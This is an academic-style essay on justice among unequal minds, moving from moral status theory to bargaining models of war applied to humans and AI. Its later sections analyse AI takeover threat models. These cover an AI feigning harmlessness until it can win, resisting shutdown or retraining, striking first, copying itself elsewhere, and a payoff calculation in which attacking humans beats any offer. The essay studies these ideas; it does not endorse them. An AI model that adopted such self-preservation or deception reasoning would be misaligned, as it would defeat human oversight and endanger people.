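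David Hume goes further in section 3 of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagines a species of rational creatures who live among humans but are so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist or make humans feel their resentment. Hume says that humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would not apply to them. They would have no property and no rights against their masters. Hume does not call this relationship of command and obedience a society, because society "supposes a degree of equality".

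In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls drew on Hume to list the "circumstances of justice", the conditions that make cooperation possible and necessary. Under these conditions, people live close together, want different things, and have too little to satisfy everyone but enough to make cooperation worthwhile. They also have roughly similar physical and mental powers, or at least no one of them can dominate the rest, so their abilities need not be nearly equal.

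### Explaining justice and justifying it

These passages leave unclear whether rough equality explains why people keep the rules or is the reason they owe it to each other to keep them.

Suppose the enhanced citizens could take Ana's savings without risking revenge or a lawsuit. If equal ability only explains why people keep the rules, the enhanced citizens will probably take the money eventually, and they will wrong her by doing so. If people owe each other justice only because they are equal in ability, taking the money may be unkind but is not unjust. Someone can easily expect them to take the money and still think it unjust, which is how most people think about bullies.

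Hobbes uses both ideas. In chapter 15 he says that people must acknowledge each other as equals even if nature has made them unequal, because people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms. On that view, a moderate gap in intelligence doesn't affect equal standing as long as the less intelligent can refuse to cooperate. But in chapter 31 he says, with God in mind, that a being of irresistible power would have the right to rule everyone simply because of its power. The argument would apply equally to a singleton, a single decision-making authority that can prevent every challenge to itself.

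Hume's remarks about the weak creatures sound like a judgment about what they are owed, but his historical examples seem to explain why stronger groups abandon justice. He says that Europeans' great superiority over American Indians tempted them to imagine that they stood toward the Indians as people would toward the weak creatures, and to throw off every restraint of justice and even of humanity. The Indians could in fact resist and resent. If Hume is right about the Europeans, merely believing in such a gap can be enough to make the stronger party abandon the rules of justice.

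Later in the book, Rawls bases the claim to equal justice on "moral personality" rather than power. A being has moral personality if it can form an idea of its own good and has a sense of justice. Rawls also says that those who can give justice are owed it. This keeps a trace of reciprocity, but giving justice requires a conscience, not strength, so Ana would qualify however far behind she fell.

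The explanatory reading supports one step in the case against large gaps, that a large gap in power leads to instability. This reading is a claim about how people behave, so evidence from history and experiments can count for or against it. On the justifying reading, ordinary humans would have no rights once a large gap existed. That gives them a strong reason to prevent the gap, but it also means they would have no grounds for complaint afterward. They would have to object while everyone is still roughly equal and they still owe each other justice. At that stage, people who foresaw the gap might reasonably agree that nobody may make himself invulnerable to the others.

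### Beings who can give nothing back

The philosopher Allen Buchanan criticised this family of views, which he called "justice as reciprocity", in the 1990 article *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice*. In some versions, people owe justice only to those who can harm or help them. In others, people owe a fair share only to those who contribute to what is shared. David Gauthier, whose *Morals by Agreement* (1986) derives morality from bargains among self-interested parties, accepts that animals and people with the most severe congenital disabilities fall outside such a morality.

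Buchanan thinks this is wrong about who is owed justice. On the "subject-centred" view he prefers, people owe justice to a being because of traits such as the ability to suffer or to live by its own plans, whatever it can do in return. A nurse who steals from a patient with advanced dementia has nothing to fear from him and loses no future favours. Most people would still say she has wronged him, not just been unkind.

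Basing justice on reciprocity also seems to give people a reason to make others helpless. If Ana's neighbours owe her justice only while she can hurt them, they could end that obligation by disarming her. A defender of reciprocity can answer that disarming her would be unjust, because she is still their equal when they do it. But this answer doesn't protect her grandchildren, who would be born unable to hurt the neighbours and so would be owed no justice.

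In later work Buchanan added that a society partly decides who can contribute to it. Dyslexia, for example, was hardly a handicap before people relied on writing. The choice between a simple and a demanding way of working together therefore determines who counts as a contributor. A theory that starts by counting contributors can't be used to judge that choice, because the count already depends on it. Wikler's argument about competence starts from much the same fact but reaches a far less comforting conclusion.

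In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum says that social contract theories confuse who designs the principles of justice with whom the principles are for. Only fairly able adults can help design the principles, but the principles can protect others too, just as people who aren't engineers are entitled to safe houses even if engineers write the building codes. Nussbaum thinks human dignity entitles everyone to a decent minimum of certain capabilities, such as health, play and control over their surroundings. She extends a similar idea to animals and adapts it to each species.

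In *Radical Cognitive Limitation*, McMahan argues against measuring how well off someone is by what is normal for their species. The human norm has shifted throughout evolution, so by this measure the lives of our remote ancestors have been getting worse, even though nothing about those lives can change now. He notes that genetic enhancement could speed up the shift. If most of Ana's neighbours took enhancements, she would become badly off by this standard even if her own life stayed the same.

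McMahan proposes to measure an individual's "fortune" by comparing their life with the best that their own nature allows, and he suggests that equality between people with very different mental capacities should be equality of fortune. He developed the idea for humans with extremely limited cognition, but it would fit a world of very unequal minds rather well. The enhanced would have to ensure that Ana does as well by her standard as they do by theirs, even if her life is less rich. But this requirement seems too easy to satisfy by lowering the standard. Someone who engineered a race of simple, contented servants could claim that the servants enjoyed excellent fortune, which was Dvorsky's worry about contented slaves.

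The subject-centred view gives the strong no selfish reason to comply, and defenders of reciprocity count this against it. But it would be odd to conclude that Ana has no right to her savings just because a thief has no selfish reason to respect it. When nobody will honour a right, its owner suffers badly, and the remedy is better enforcement.

Humans might also want to be careful about relying on reciprocity while they are the stronger party. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider how humans should share resources with conscious minds that run on computers. They observe that some theories based on bargaining power would entitle humans to a large share as long as humans are much more powerful than the digital minds. They think this comes very close to "might makes right". It would also leave humans with no answer if digital minds became the stronger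 party and made the same argument.

### Whether moral status has a ceiling

The subject-centred view protects ordinary humans by basing justice on what they are. But if a much more intelligent being is something more, the same view could require people to give it more than they give each other.

Moral status determines which protections a being can claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes the highest recognised kind, "full" moral status, as mainly a very strong presumption against destroying a being, experimenting on it or directly making it suffer. Normal adult humans have full moral status. Philosophers disagree about whether anything could have a higher status.

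The answer depends partly on whether status rises with intelligence or is held equally by everyone above a threshold, like the right to vote, which citizens gain at eighteen and have no more of at sixty. If status rose with intelligence, people would already rank below their cleverer neighbours. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, says he knows of nobody who holds a strictly proportional view of this kind.

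Buchanan defends a threshold view of moral status in *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009). On the account he discusses most, the relevant capacity is being able to act on reasons, hold others accountable for their conduct, and be held accountable by them. Everyone who has this capacity has the same status, however well they use it. If someone improved a person's reasoning, the result would presumably be "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being". Buchanan grants that the idea of a higher status is not incoherent, but he finds it unconvincing because nobody has said what the higher threshold would be.

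This matches how people behave. A promise to a Nobel laureate is no more binding than a promise to a bus driver, and a surgeon may not take a kidney from a dull patient to save a brilliant one. But Kirby (2024) points out in *The Problem of Basic Equality* that something must explain why all or nearly all humans are each other's equals while other beings are not, and the explanation is surprisingly hard to find.

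McMahan (2008), in *Challenges to Human Equality*, raises three problems with basing equal standing on a mental capacity. If such a capacity gives humans higher standing than animals, it is strange that differences in it should matter enormously below a threshold and not at all above it. Children also develop gradually, so it is hard to believe that one more small step in learning makes a child everyone's equal. Finally, a threshold high enough to exclude chimpanzees would also seem to exclude young children and some adults.

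Rawls answered the first of these worries by arguing that moral personality is like being inside a circle. All points inside a circle are equally inside it, even though some are nearer the edge. The comparison shows that equality above a threshold is logically possible, but not why being inside the circle should matter so much and the distance from the edge so little.

McMahan tries adding an intermediate band. People may trade the interests of beings below it against one another, as many think they may with mice. Every being above it has the strongest protection against sacrifice that applies to anyone of human ability, and beings within it have protection somewhere in between. This makes the transition in childhood less abrupt, but it remains strange that differences in ability above the band don't affect protection. He also allows in passing that aliens with much greater capacities than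 any human might have even stronger protection.

The usual defence of human equality, that we are all above the threshold for equal standing, is weaker than most people assume, and it was weak long before anyone proposed enhancement. This is not a good reason to give up equality. People are surer that slavery is wrong than they are of any theory of why, and they were right to reject slavery without waiting for one. But a posthuman philosopher could fairly ask ordinary humans to support that defence.

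Christiano (2014) ends his defence of equality with two options for someone who accepts that persons differ in their capacity for reason. One is to conclude that they also differ somewhat in status, while remaining equal in another respect. The other is to treat differences above a threshold as differences in natural talent, which call for redistribution but do not affect status. If the second is right, the enhanced citizens' intelligence gives them no extra claims against Ana. If anything, it gives her a claim against them, since they were luckier.

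### The argument for a status above persons

McMahan tests the idea of a ceiling on moral standing with "supra-persons", beings who are further above humans in mental capacity than humans are above apes. He notes that most people accept that killing one innocent person could be permissible if it were the only way to prevent the murder of enough others. Suppose that takes about 1,000 others. He finds it not implausible that killing one ordinary human might be permissible to save only 950 supra-persons, or 900, and that killing one supra-person might be permissible only if it saved 1,100 ordinary humans, or even 2,000.

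McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that more of the same capacities would not produce this result. But human self-consciousness seems to have emerged from the combined improvement of simpler capacities in animals, and further improvement might produce something equally new. McMahan suggests that supra-persons could have the kind of free will that many people wrongly believe they have. Or they might experience another person's feelings directly while reflecting on them from their own point of view, which could make them far better moral agents than ordinary empathy allows. He concedes that these speculations prove nothing, but he finds the idea that humans happen to occupy the top category "too congenial to be true" and suspects that self-interest is behind it.

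Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, argues more confidently that there are statuses above persons. He borrows a distinction between strong and weak thresholds from the philosopher Thomas Douglas. No improvement beyond a strong threshold raises status, whereas large improvements beyond a weak one might, though moderate ones do not. Entry to an intermediate language class is a weak threshold, because students of quite different ability share the class but one who improves enough moves up to the advanced class. If personhood is a weak threshold, everyone alive today can have equal status even though a vastly more capable being could rank higher.

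Agar then explains why nobody can describe the higher category. If it is defined by a way of reasoning, anyone who fully understood the definition could reason that way and would already belong. He compares this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which people can repeat without understanding. He argues by induction instead. Rocks have no status, sheep have some, and persons have more. Practical reasoning has no upper limit, so there is probably at least one more step somewhere above humans. He thinks that sincere and much cleverer beings would be better able to find it, and that humans should in principle defer to them, as mathematics students defer to people with greater skill.

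A sheep has higher moral status than a rock because it can feel, and persons have higher status than sheep, on Buchanan's account, because they can answer for what they do. Each step up came with a new kind of capacity. An induction from these cases therefore gives some reason to expect a still higher status for beings with another new capacity that matters morally, as McMahan proposes, but not for beings who only reason better.

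Self-interest is also a problem for the appeal to deference. In one of Agar's examples, a mathematician gains nothing from convincing a student that 0.999 recurring equals 1. Beings who claimed to outrank humans would gain a great deal if humans agreed. Even if they were sincere, they could still be wrong, as people often are about their own importance. McMahan's suspicion of self-interest is fair, but it applies to these beings as well as to humans.

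### Would it be wrong to create them?

Annas and colleagues fear that posthumans would break the moral rules, while Agar worries about what would happen if they followed them. He assumes an orderly world in which "post-persons", beings of higher status than persons, treat ordinary humans exactly as they deserve, and he fears that ordinary humans would deserve much less than they are used to.

A lower rank in emergencies might not matter much, because emergencies that justify killing someone are rare, but people also sacrifice beings of lower status to gain benefits. For example, they infect monkeys to study human diseases, and most people think this is permissible when the benefit is large enough. Agar calls such cases "supreme opportunities" and asks why it is now impermissible to treat a person this way. If the reason is that persons can act on reasons, it would still be impermissible after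 post-persons arrived, but it would become permissible if the reason is that persons have the highest status of anyone involved. He thinks known cases support the second explanation, and that humans might make ideal laboratory subjects because they are closely related to post-persons.

He doesn't expect the victims to receive much in return. For example, monkeys helped to produce a treatment for Parkinson's disease, but no monkey is placed ahead of a human on the waiting list for it. He concludes that people should avoid the risk, since nobody has a duty to create post-persons. He compares this with cutting greenhouse gas emissions, where the bad outcome is uncertain but serious enough to justify precautions.

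The evidence he gives doesn't settle which of his two explanations is right, and a great deal depends on the choice. Monkeys lack both the highest status and the ability to argue about what others may do to them, so their treatment fits either explanation. But the explanation from reasons seems better in itself, because it makes sacrificing someone wrong on account of something about him. Under the other explanation, his protection depends on whether a being of higher status happens to exist. It would be strange if a person could lose his right not to be dissected because such a being was born far away.

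Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts that higher statuses are possible but rejects the conclusion. He points out that animals fare badly among humans partly because humans mistreat them, whereas post-persons, by assumption, mistreat nobody. The right comparison is therefore with a world in which humans treat animals only as morality permits, and it is not so clear that animals there would be worse off than if humans had never existed.

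Douglas adds that even uncompensated harms might be worth accepting. He imagines an observer with godlike powers deciding whether to add humans to a world that has every other present-day animal. Adding humans will make the other animals' lives worse, but many of the humans will have rich and fulfilling lives. He doesn't think it is clear that adding them would be wrong, and the same might hold for post-persons. If existing people became post-persons, actual individuals would also benefit.

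The observer in this story gives up nothing, so the decision is easier for the observer than it would be for the animals. Ordinary humans would be deciding about themselves and their unenhanced children, and it is not obviously selfish to refuse to create beings who could permissibly experiment on them. But if they refused because future beings have no claim to exist, they would need to limit that reasoning. Shulman and Bostrom note that a strict view that people have duties only to those who already exist would also remove any moral reason to protect future generations from climate change. Agar needs only the milder claim that nobody has to create new beings if doing so would make others worse off, which seems defensible.

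### Gaining more and counting for more

A being could have strong claims on resources without having higher moral status than humans. Shulman and Bostrom call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. A "super-patient" has superhuman moral status, so its interests count for more than equally strong human interests. Shulman and Bostrom consider super-patients more controversial, since many philosophers hold that nothing can exceed full moral status.

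Suppose that a town has 11 units of energy to divide between Ana and one newcomer. One unit gives Ana a month of good life. If the newcomer is a super-beneficiary, one unit gives it ten months, and each month counts the same as one of hers. If it is a super-patient, one unit gives it a single month, but that month counts ten times as much. The division depends on which of these it is and on the rule the town uses:

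| Rule | Super-beneficiary and Ana | Super-patient and Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Produce the greatest total, weighted by status | 11 units and 0 | 11 units and 0 |
| Give both the same length of good life | 1 unit and 10 | 5.5 units and 5.5 |
| Divide the energy in proportion to status | 5.5 units and 5.5 | 10 units and 1 |

If the town cares only about the total, Ana gets nothing whichever kind of newcomer arrives. But the super-beneficiary is a danger to her only under that sort of rule. If the town wants them to do equally well, she gets ten times as much as the super-beneficiary, because it needs so little. The super-patient is harder to live with, because fairness itself requires favoring it.

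Equal shares would not protect Ana if the newcomer copied itself, though. If there were 109 of them, everyone would get a tenth of a unit, which would keep Ana alive for three days and each copy for a month. Shulman and Bostrom raise this problem for a universal basic income that includes digital minds. They suggest limits on copying, and argue that people would probably accept similar limits on human reproduction if anyone could make a baby every few minutes.

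Neither kind of being has to be especially intelligent. Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways digital minds could gain more from resources than humans do, including needing fewer resources to sustain, running faster, feeling more intense pleasure and having desires that are very easy to satisfy. A simple mind in constant bliss could be a super-beneficiary. A brilliant strategist that felt nothing would gain no well-being if well-being consists in pleasure, and one whose only wish was to rearrange the galaxy would need enormous resources to satisfy it. Greater intelligence may still help, since friendship, knowledge and difficult achievements require some mental ability, and McMahan thinks that lives without such goods are much less good. But it is a further assumption that a more intelligent mind would get more of these goods from each unit of energy.

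Greater intelligence does not prove higher status. A being could be very intelligent without feeling anything, caring about anyone or holding itself accountable. If status depends on those capacities, an artificial mind could be more intelligent than any human and still have lower status than a sheep, which can feel.

The distinction also weakens McMahan's example. He stipulates that supra-persons live longer than humans and have a greater capacity for well-being. Perhaps saving 900 of them could justify a killing that would otherwise require saving 1,000 people simply because each supra-person would lose more by dying. They would then be something like super-beneficiaries, with the same status as everyone else. To show that they had higher status, McMahan would need an example in which they had ordinary lifespans and an ordinary capacity for well-being, and the lower number would then be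 much less plausible.

Shulman and Bostrom think humans and super-beneficiaries could both do extremely well from a compromise. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. Someone who cared only about total welfare would find the compromise almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Ordinary humans might find it at least 90 per cent as good as having everything themselves, because advanced digital minds could create so much wealth that even a tiny share would be many times present wealth.

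Humans could not enforce this bargain if digital minds outnumbered and outpaced them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold it, which is close to Hughes's proposal to limit the character of posthumans but not their intelligence. They admit that designing someone to consent may be objectionable in itself, as it would be if parents engineered a child's loyalties. Unless humans kept some other leverage, they would also depend on gentle treatment from digital minds, much as Hume's creatures depend on it from their neighbours, though humans would have a strong moral claim to it.

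## What bargaining and trade models say about unequal parties

A moral claim protects people only if the stronger party respects it or has some reason of its own to leave them alone. Political scientists have studied the second possibility for decades, mostly with mathematical models of two states that want the same territory. The models assume little more than that each side has a goal, pursues it sensibly and would win a fight with some probability, so they could also apply to enhanced humans or artificial minds. They represent near-parity as a probability close to one half, so one can change that probability and see whether peace breaks down.

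### Why the stronger side might not fight

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) begins with the fact that war harms both sides. Both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever the war would have decided and avoid the losses. An explanation of a war between sensible parties therefore has to include why they failed to make a deal, not just that one of them expected to win.

In his example, two people may keep $100 if they can agree on how to split it. Or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less the $20), so neither will accept less than that. Any split that gives each person more than $30 leaves both better off than a fight.

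In the general version, the whole prize is worth 1. A wins a fight with probability p, and fighting loses A a share a of the prize and B a share b. Fighting is therefore worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. A prefers a deal to fighting if A's share is above p − a, and B prefers a deal if A's share is below p + b. Any share between these limits suits both sides, and the range is a + b wide whatever p is. Making A stronger raises p, which moves the range up but doesn't shrink it unless p + b exceeds 1, because A can't get more than the whole prize.

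If fighting costs each side 0.02, the possible bargains are as follows:

| A's chance of winning | Shares for A that both prefer to fighting | Most that B can get |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.90 | 0.88 to 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 to 1 | 0.03 |

In the last row the range would run to 1.01, but it stops at 1 because A can't get more than the whole prize. B would lose 0.01 on average by fighting, so it would rather give up the whole prize than fight.

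A gap in power doesn't by itself give either side a reason to fight, which would be a serious problem for the near-parity principle if instability meant only war. But instability here also includes subjugation and the removal of rights, and the last column is much less reassuring about those. The most B can get is 1 − p + a, its own chance of winning plus the damage it can do to A. This is close to what Mohseni calls leverage, and both parts shrink as A pulls ahead. In the imagined country, Ana and the other ordinary humans could live in peace on three per cent of everything, and the other side could decide whether they had a vote.

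The result also requires a prize that the parties can divide. Some disputes can seem all-or-nothing, such as whether to switch off an artificial mind, or which prince should take the Spanish throne, the question that set off the Franco-Prussian war. Fearon doubts that many disputes are indivisible. The parties can usually add money, bring in another issue or take turns, and he mentions Mafia bosses who shared out construction contracts by lottery. Two princes could have reigned in alternate years, and an artificial mind could run on alternate days. He concedes that alternating kings would have offended too many conventions to be workable, but those conventions are a political obstacle and don't make the throne itself impossible to share.

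### Misjudging the other side

One of Fearon's two main explanations for war is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has reasons to lie about them. If both people in the $100 example are certain they would win, each values fighting at $80, and no split can give both that much. Talking may not help, because a side can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength, and revealing its plans to prove its strength may spoil them.

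The opposite incentive can also exist. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that an AI with dangerous goals would have reason to look harmless if it were weaker than humans, until it could win. Humans would then misjudge both the strength and the aims of the party they were bargaining with.

Fearon also leaves out disagreements that arise only because one party copes better with a complicated problem, and these matter a lot for unequal minds. On a standard definition of rationality, two rational parties with the same information must reach the same estimate of who would win, so he counts such disagreements as a limit on the parties' rationality, not as a rational cause of war. This is a reasonable way to study states, whose analysts are all human. But an artificial mind and a human general could read the same information about two armies and come to very different conclusions,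 and the general might have no way to tell whether the mind was right or bluffing. A gap in intelligence could therefore lead to war through misjudgement, even though a gap in power alone would not. The risk is probably greatest for middling gaps, because even a poor analyst can usually tell when one side is overwhelmingly strong.

*War Is in the Error Term* replies that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular crisis ends in fighting is partly chance. If so, models of this kind can identify dangerous situations but can't predict which of them will end in war.

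### When shares don't match power

Scholars of international relations have also long disagreed about near-parity. One school expects peace when power is evenly balanced, while the other expects it when one side is far stronger, because the weak side wouldn't dare to fight and the strong side wouldn't need to. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, found that both schools had overlooked two opposing effects. As one side gets weaker, it becomes more willing to accept any particular demand, which makes war less likely. But the other side knows this and demands more, which makes war more likely.

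To see which effect is stronger, Powell modelled two states that take turns proposing a division of territory. At each turn a state can accept the other's offer, make a counteroffer or attack. Both know p, but neither knows exactly how much the other would suffer in a war. Each state already holds part of the territory, and A's share is q. A state is dissatisfied if it prefers fighting to keeping what it has, and at most one state can be dissatisfied. If both are satisfied, neither can credibly threaten to fight, and the division stays the same. If one is dissatisfied, the other makes the offer that best balances giving up territory against risking an attack. Because it can only estimate how much the dissatisfied state would suffer in a war, it sometimes offers too little to prevent one.

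When the states neither like nor dislike risk, and each thinks the other's costs could equally well be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of war is d − d², where d is the difference between p and q. It rises to a quarter when d is one half and stays there. Some examples:

| A's chance of winning | A's present share | Probability of war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
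| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

The exact numbers depend on those assumptions about costs. The more important finding, which holds as long as neither state enjoys risk, is that war is least likely when each state's share matches its power. War is therefore more likely between two equally strong parties when one has nearly everything than between two very unequal parties whose shares are just as unequal.

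This is a problem for anyone who wants both peace and equality. If the enhanced humans and artificial minds of the imagined country would win nine fights in ten, the country is in the last row of the table, and its equal citizenship is part of what makes the strong dissatisfied. The country could reduce the danger by narrowing the gap in power, as the near-parity principle recommends, or by letting the strong take more, which would be peaceful but unjust. A third option is Hughes's proposal to preserve posthumans' fellow-feeling, which in the model would change what the strong want, so that they no longer count a fair share for Ana as a loss.

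Powell acknowledges that his model has only two states. This matters because some theorists think peace depends on how many coalitions could form to block a would-be ruler, and a world with many levels of intelligence would presumably contain many possible coalitions. He also acknowledges that the model holds power fixed and ignores the possibility that gaining territory makes a state stronger.

### A gap that is still opening

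In his other main answer, Fearon drops the assumption that power stays fixed. In what he calls a commitment problem, both sides prefer some deal to war, but at least one of them would later have an incentive to break it.

Suppose A and B now have an even chance of winning a war (p = 0.5), but A's chance will rise to 0.9 next period and stay there. As in Powell's model, war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1 a period from the time it is fought. Both sides value a benefit next period at 0.9 of the same benefit now, so a steady income of 1 a period is worth 10 in total.

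If B fights now, it can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 a period, or 4.0 in all. If B keeps the peace, the most it can get this period is the whole prize, worth 1. From the next period on, A would rather fight than accept less than 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so B can get at most 0.2 a period, which is worth 1.8 today. Peace is therefore worth at most 2.8 to B, so B attacks. In Fearon's own version, A makes all the demands, so B would get nothing after the shift and peace would be worth only 1.

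Both sides lose by fighting, since war is worth 4 to each and an even split for ever would be worth 5. A would gladly promise that split today, but B knows that A could get 8 by fighting next period. Neither side is hostile or mistaken about the other's motives. B fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even though it doesn't expect A to attack. If A's chance of winning had been 0.9 from the beginning, fighting would have been worth nothing to B, and B would have accepted almost any terms. A growing gap in power can therefore be more dangerous than a larger one that already exists.

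Some ordinary humans in the imagined country feel much the same temptation when they wonder whether to switch off the artificial minds while they still can. Fearon thinks such motives are fairly common in practice, and quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

Powell (2006) traces several kinds of bargaining breakdown to large, rapid shifts in power. Suppose instead that A's chance of winning rises by only 0.05 a period and takes eight periods to reach 0.9. B then loses little by waiting one more period, and A can compensate it for that loss. With the same costs and discounting, A can keep the peace by giving B 0.85 of the prize in the first period, 0.80 in the second, and so on down to 0.50 in the eighth. After that, A could leave B with nothing. Slower change therefore makes war avoidable and gives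 B a share of the prize while it can still threaten to fight, but B ends up as weak as it would after a rapid shift.

A rising party can also keep the peace by giving away some of its new strength, or by not acquiring it. Fearon interprets this as the reason for an old diplomatic custom in which a state that gained territory let its rivals take some too. An artificial mind might leave its electricity supply in human hands for the same reason. This would reassure people only if the mind couldn't easily take control of the supply later.

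By the same arithmetic, some attempts to reach near-parity could provoke an attack. In the reverse of the example, the weak side is about to catch up, which will cut the strong side's chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.5. The strong side can expect 8 from fighting now and at most 6.4 from peace, so it attacks. Dvorsky's plan to uplift apes and dolphins wouldn't provoke an attack, because the strong would be doing the uplifting and could stop at any time. Ordinary humans about to catch up with posthumans by their own efforts would be at greater risk.

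Surprise attacks raise a related difficulty. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would prefer living in peace to a fair duel. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise not to shoot. Meeting every day doesn't help, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. In the model, stable peace is impossible if striking first, rather than second, raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, a + b. If A wins 60 per cent of the time when it attacks and 40 per cent when it defends, and war costs each side 0.05, then each side needs at least 0.55 of what is in dispute to stay peaceful, which adds up to more than the whole. Fearon doubts that this alone has caused many wars, since even in July 1914 Europe's leaders didn't reason this way. A contest between humans and machines might be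 closer to the model if the humans could win by shutting the machines down first, and the machines by first copying themselves somewhere else.

### Contracts between humans and AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) apply this kind of reasoning to AI. They consider systems that have goals partly in conflict with human goals, can anticipate what others will do, and are powerful enough that they might defeat humans but couldn't be sure of it. They treat humans as one player and AI systems as the other, much as theorists of war treat a country as one player. As in Mohseni's model, the systems need not be conscious.

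Under present law, an AI system is its maker's property. If its goals overlapped with its owner's by forty per cent, the owner would want to replace it with one whose goals overlapped by eighty. The system could foresee this, and would have reason to resist, since it can't achieve its goals after someone has switched it off or rewritten them. Humans could foresee the resistance and act sooner. Salib and Goldstein conclude that the two sides would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Made-up payoffs show the structure, with the human payoff first in each pair:

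| | AI systems keep the peace | AI systems attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

They think the obvious legal remedies fail. Threatening to punish the systems adds little, because they already expect to be shut down. Humans can't credibly promise to keep honouring a right not to be switched off as the systems become more capable, and such a right makes one side better off only by making the other worse off. A grand peace treaty wouldn't work either, because there would be nobody left to sue after a serious breach.

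Instead, they would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. Humans might supply computing power and get a cancer drug in return. Each contract would be small enough for ordinary courts to enforce and would leave both sides a little better off. A successful attack would end all future deals, so the more the deals are worth, the less attractive an attack becomes. They think political rights are probably unnecessary for this purpose. They add that property gives an AI system something to lose, so fines and other penalties could start to deter it.

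Suppose trade raises each side's payoff for mutual peace from 3 to 10. Attacking a peaceful partner yields only 4, so neither side wants to attack if it expects peace. But a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking too, which yields 1 instead of 0. Trade therefore makes peace possible but not certain, because each side has to be fairly confident that the other wants it. Fearon thinks two parties in this position could settle on peace by talking. Salib and Goldstein give law a similar role, since everyone can see the rule and expects everyone else to follow it.

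This also partly answers the gunslinger problem. Repeated interaction doesn't help while each gunslinger would rather have the other dead, but a gunslinger has a good reason not to shoot a rival who is also the only doctor in town. That reason is enough only if he expects to need a doctor more than he wants his rival's ranch.

However, the contracts that make peace valuable under this proposal could also shift power so quickly that peace becomes hard to keep. An AI system that could own property could also save and invest, and if it did so much faster than humans, its power would grow quickly. Salib and Goldstein discuss the worry that such systems would use their rights to empower themselves and then harm humans, and they think this is less likely than it seems. But by Fearon's reasoning, humans might be the ones to attack, because they could see their position declining and would have no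 assurance about the terms they would get later.

Salib and Goldstein don't claim that rights would restrain every AI system. Humans can simply control a weak system, while one that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them.

### When one side is sure to win

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives a more pessimistic view of how long a deal would last. According to the paper, humans could strike a mutually beneficial bargain with a useful AI that wanted to preserve itself and couldn't yet take over, but the AI would probably honour the bargain only until it could. Agreements between human groups tend to work, the paper argues, when neither side can be sure of winning. For example, two countries that can each destroy the other with nuclear weapons have a stable arrangement, but it ends if one finds a reliable way to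 strike without being destroyed in return.

In Fearon's model, a party that is certain to win a war can still prefer a settlement, because fighting causes losses even for the winner. If A would lose the equivalent of 0.02 of the prize by fighting, it would rather take 0.99 of the prize without fighting than win all of it in a war. But because A is certain to win, B can demand only a very small share.

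However, Fearon assumes that a and b are positive, so each side loses by fighting, apart from any prize it wins. An AI that cared intensely about its own survival might instead gain from fighting, even apart from the prize, because humans who were still alive and free could always try to switch it off. Suppose that it has a 0.99 chance of winning, that it loses 0.02 by fighting, and that permanently removing the danger is worth 0.05 to it. Fighting is then worth 0.99 − 0.02 + 0.05 = 1.02, which is more than the whole prize. Humans could offer everything they owned and it still wouldn't be enough, because the AI wants them to be unable to threaten it.

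The paper's conclusion therefore depends less on the balance of power than on how much the strong party fears the weak one. If the gap is wide enough, the strong party may have very little to fear, just as people don't exterminate hedgehogs to protect themselves. A moderately stronger AI, which would probably win a conflict but would still fear being switched off, may have more reason to attack than a vastly stronger one. But the vastly stronger AI might still do humans enormous harm if it wanted their land.

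### Comparative advantage and its limit

The hope that a much stronger party would keep trading with a weaker one rests on comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Salib and Goldstein use it to argue that humans may remain useful to AI systems long after the systems surpass them at every valuable task.

For example, suppose that Ana and an artificial mind with a robot body both want machine designs and building repairs:

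| | Designs in an hour | Or repairs in an hour | What one repair costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial mind | 100 | 10 | 10 designs |
| Ana | 1 | 2 | half a design |

The mind is a hundred times better than Ana at designs and five times better at repairs. But for each repair, the mind gives up time in which it could have produced ten designs, while Ana gives up only half a design. Both therefore gain if Ana trades repairs for designs at any rate between half a design and ten designs per repair. Suppose they agree on four designs per repair.

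If Ana works alone for ten hours, split equally between designs and repairs, she ends the day with 5 designs and 10 repairs. If she spends all ten hours on repairs and trades 10 of the 20 to the mind for 40 designs, she ends with 40 designs and 10 repairs. The mind could make 100 designs in the time those 10 repairs would take it, so after giving Ana 40 it is 60 designs better off.

If the mind were a thousand times faster at both tasks, it would still give up ten designs for each repair, so the same bargain would still benefit both of them, and Ana would earn as much as before. Both can gain however large the gap between them is, as long as it is wider in one task than in the other. But the mind's gain would now be tiny. It could produce 60 designs in about two seconds, and if explaining the job to Ana and checking her work took longer than that, it would do the repairs itself.

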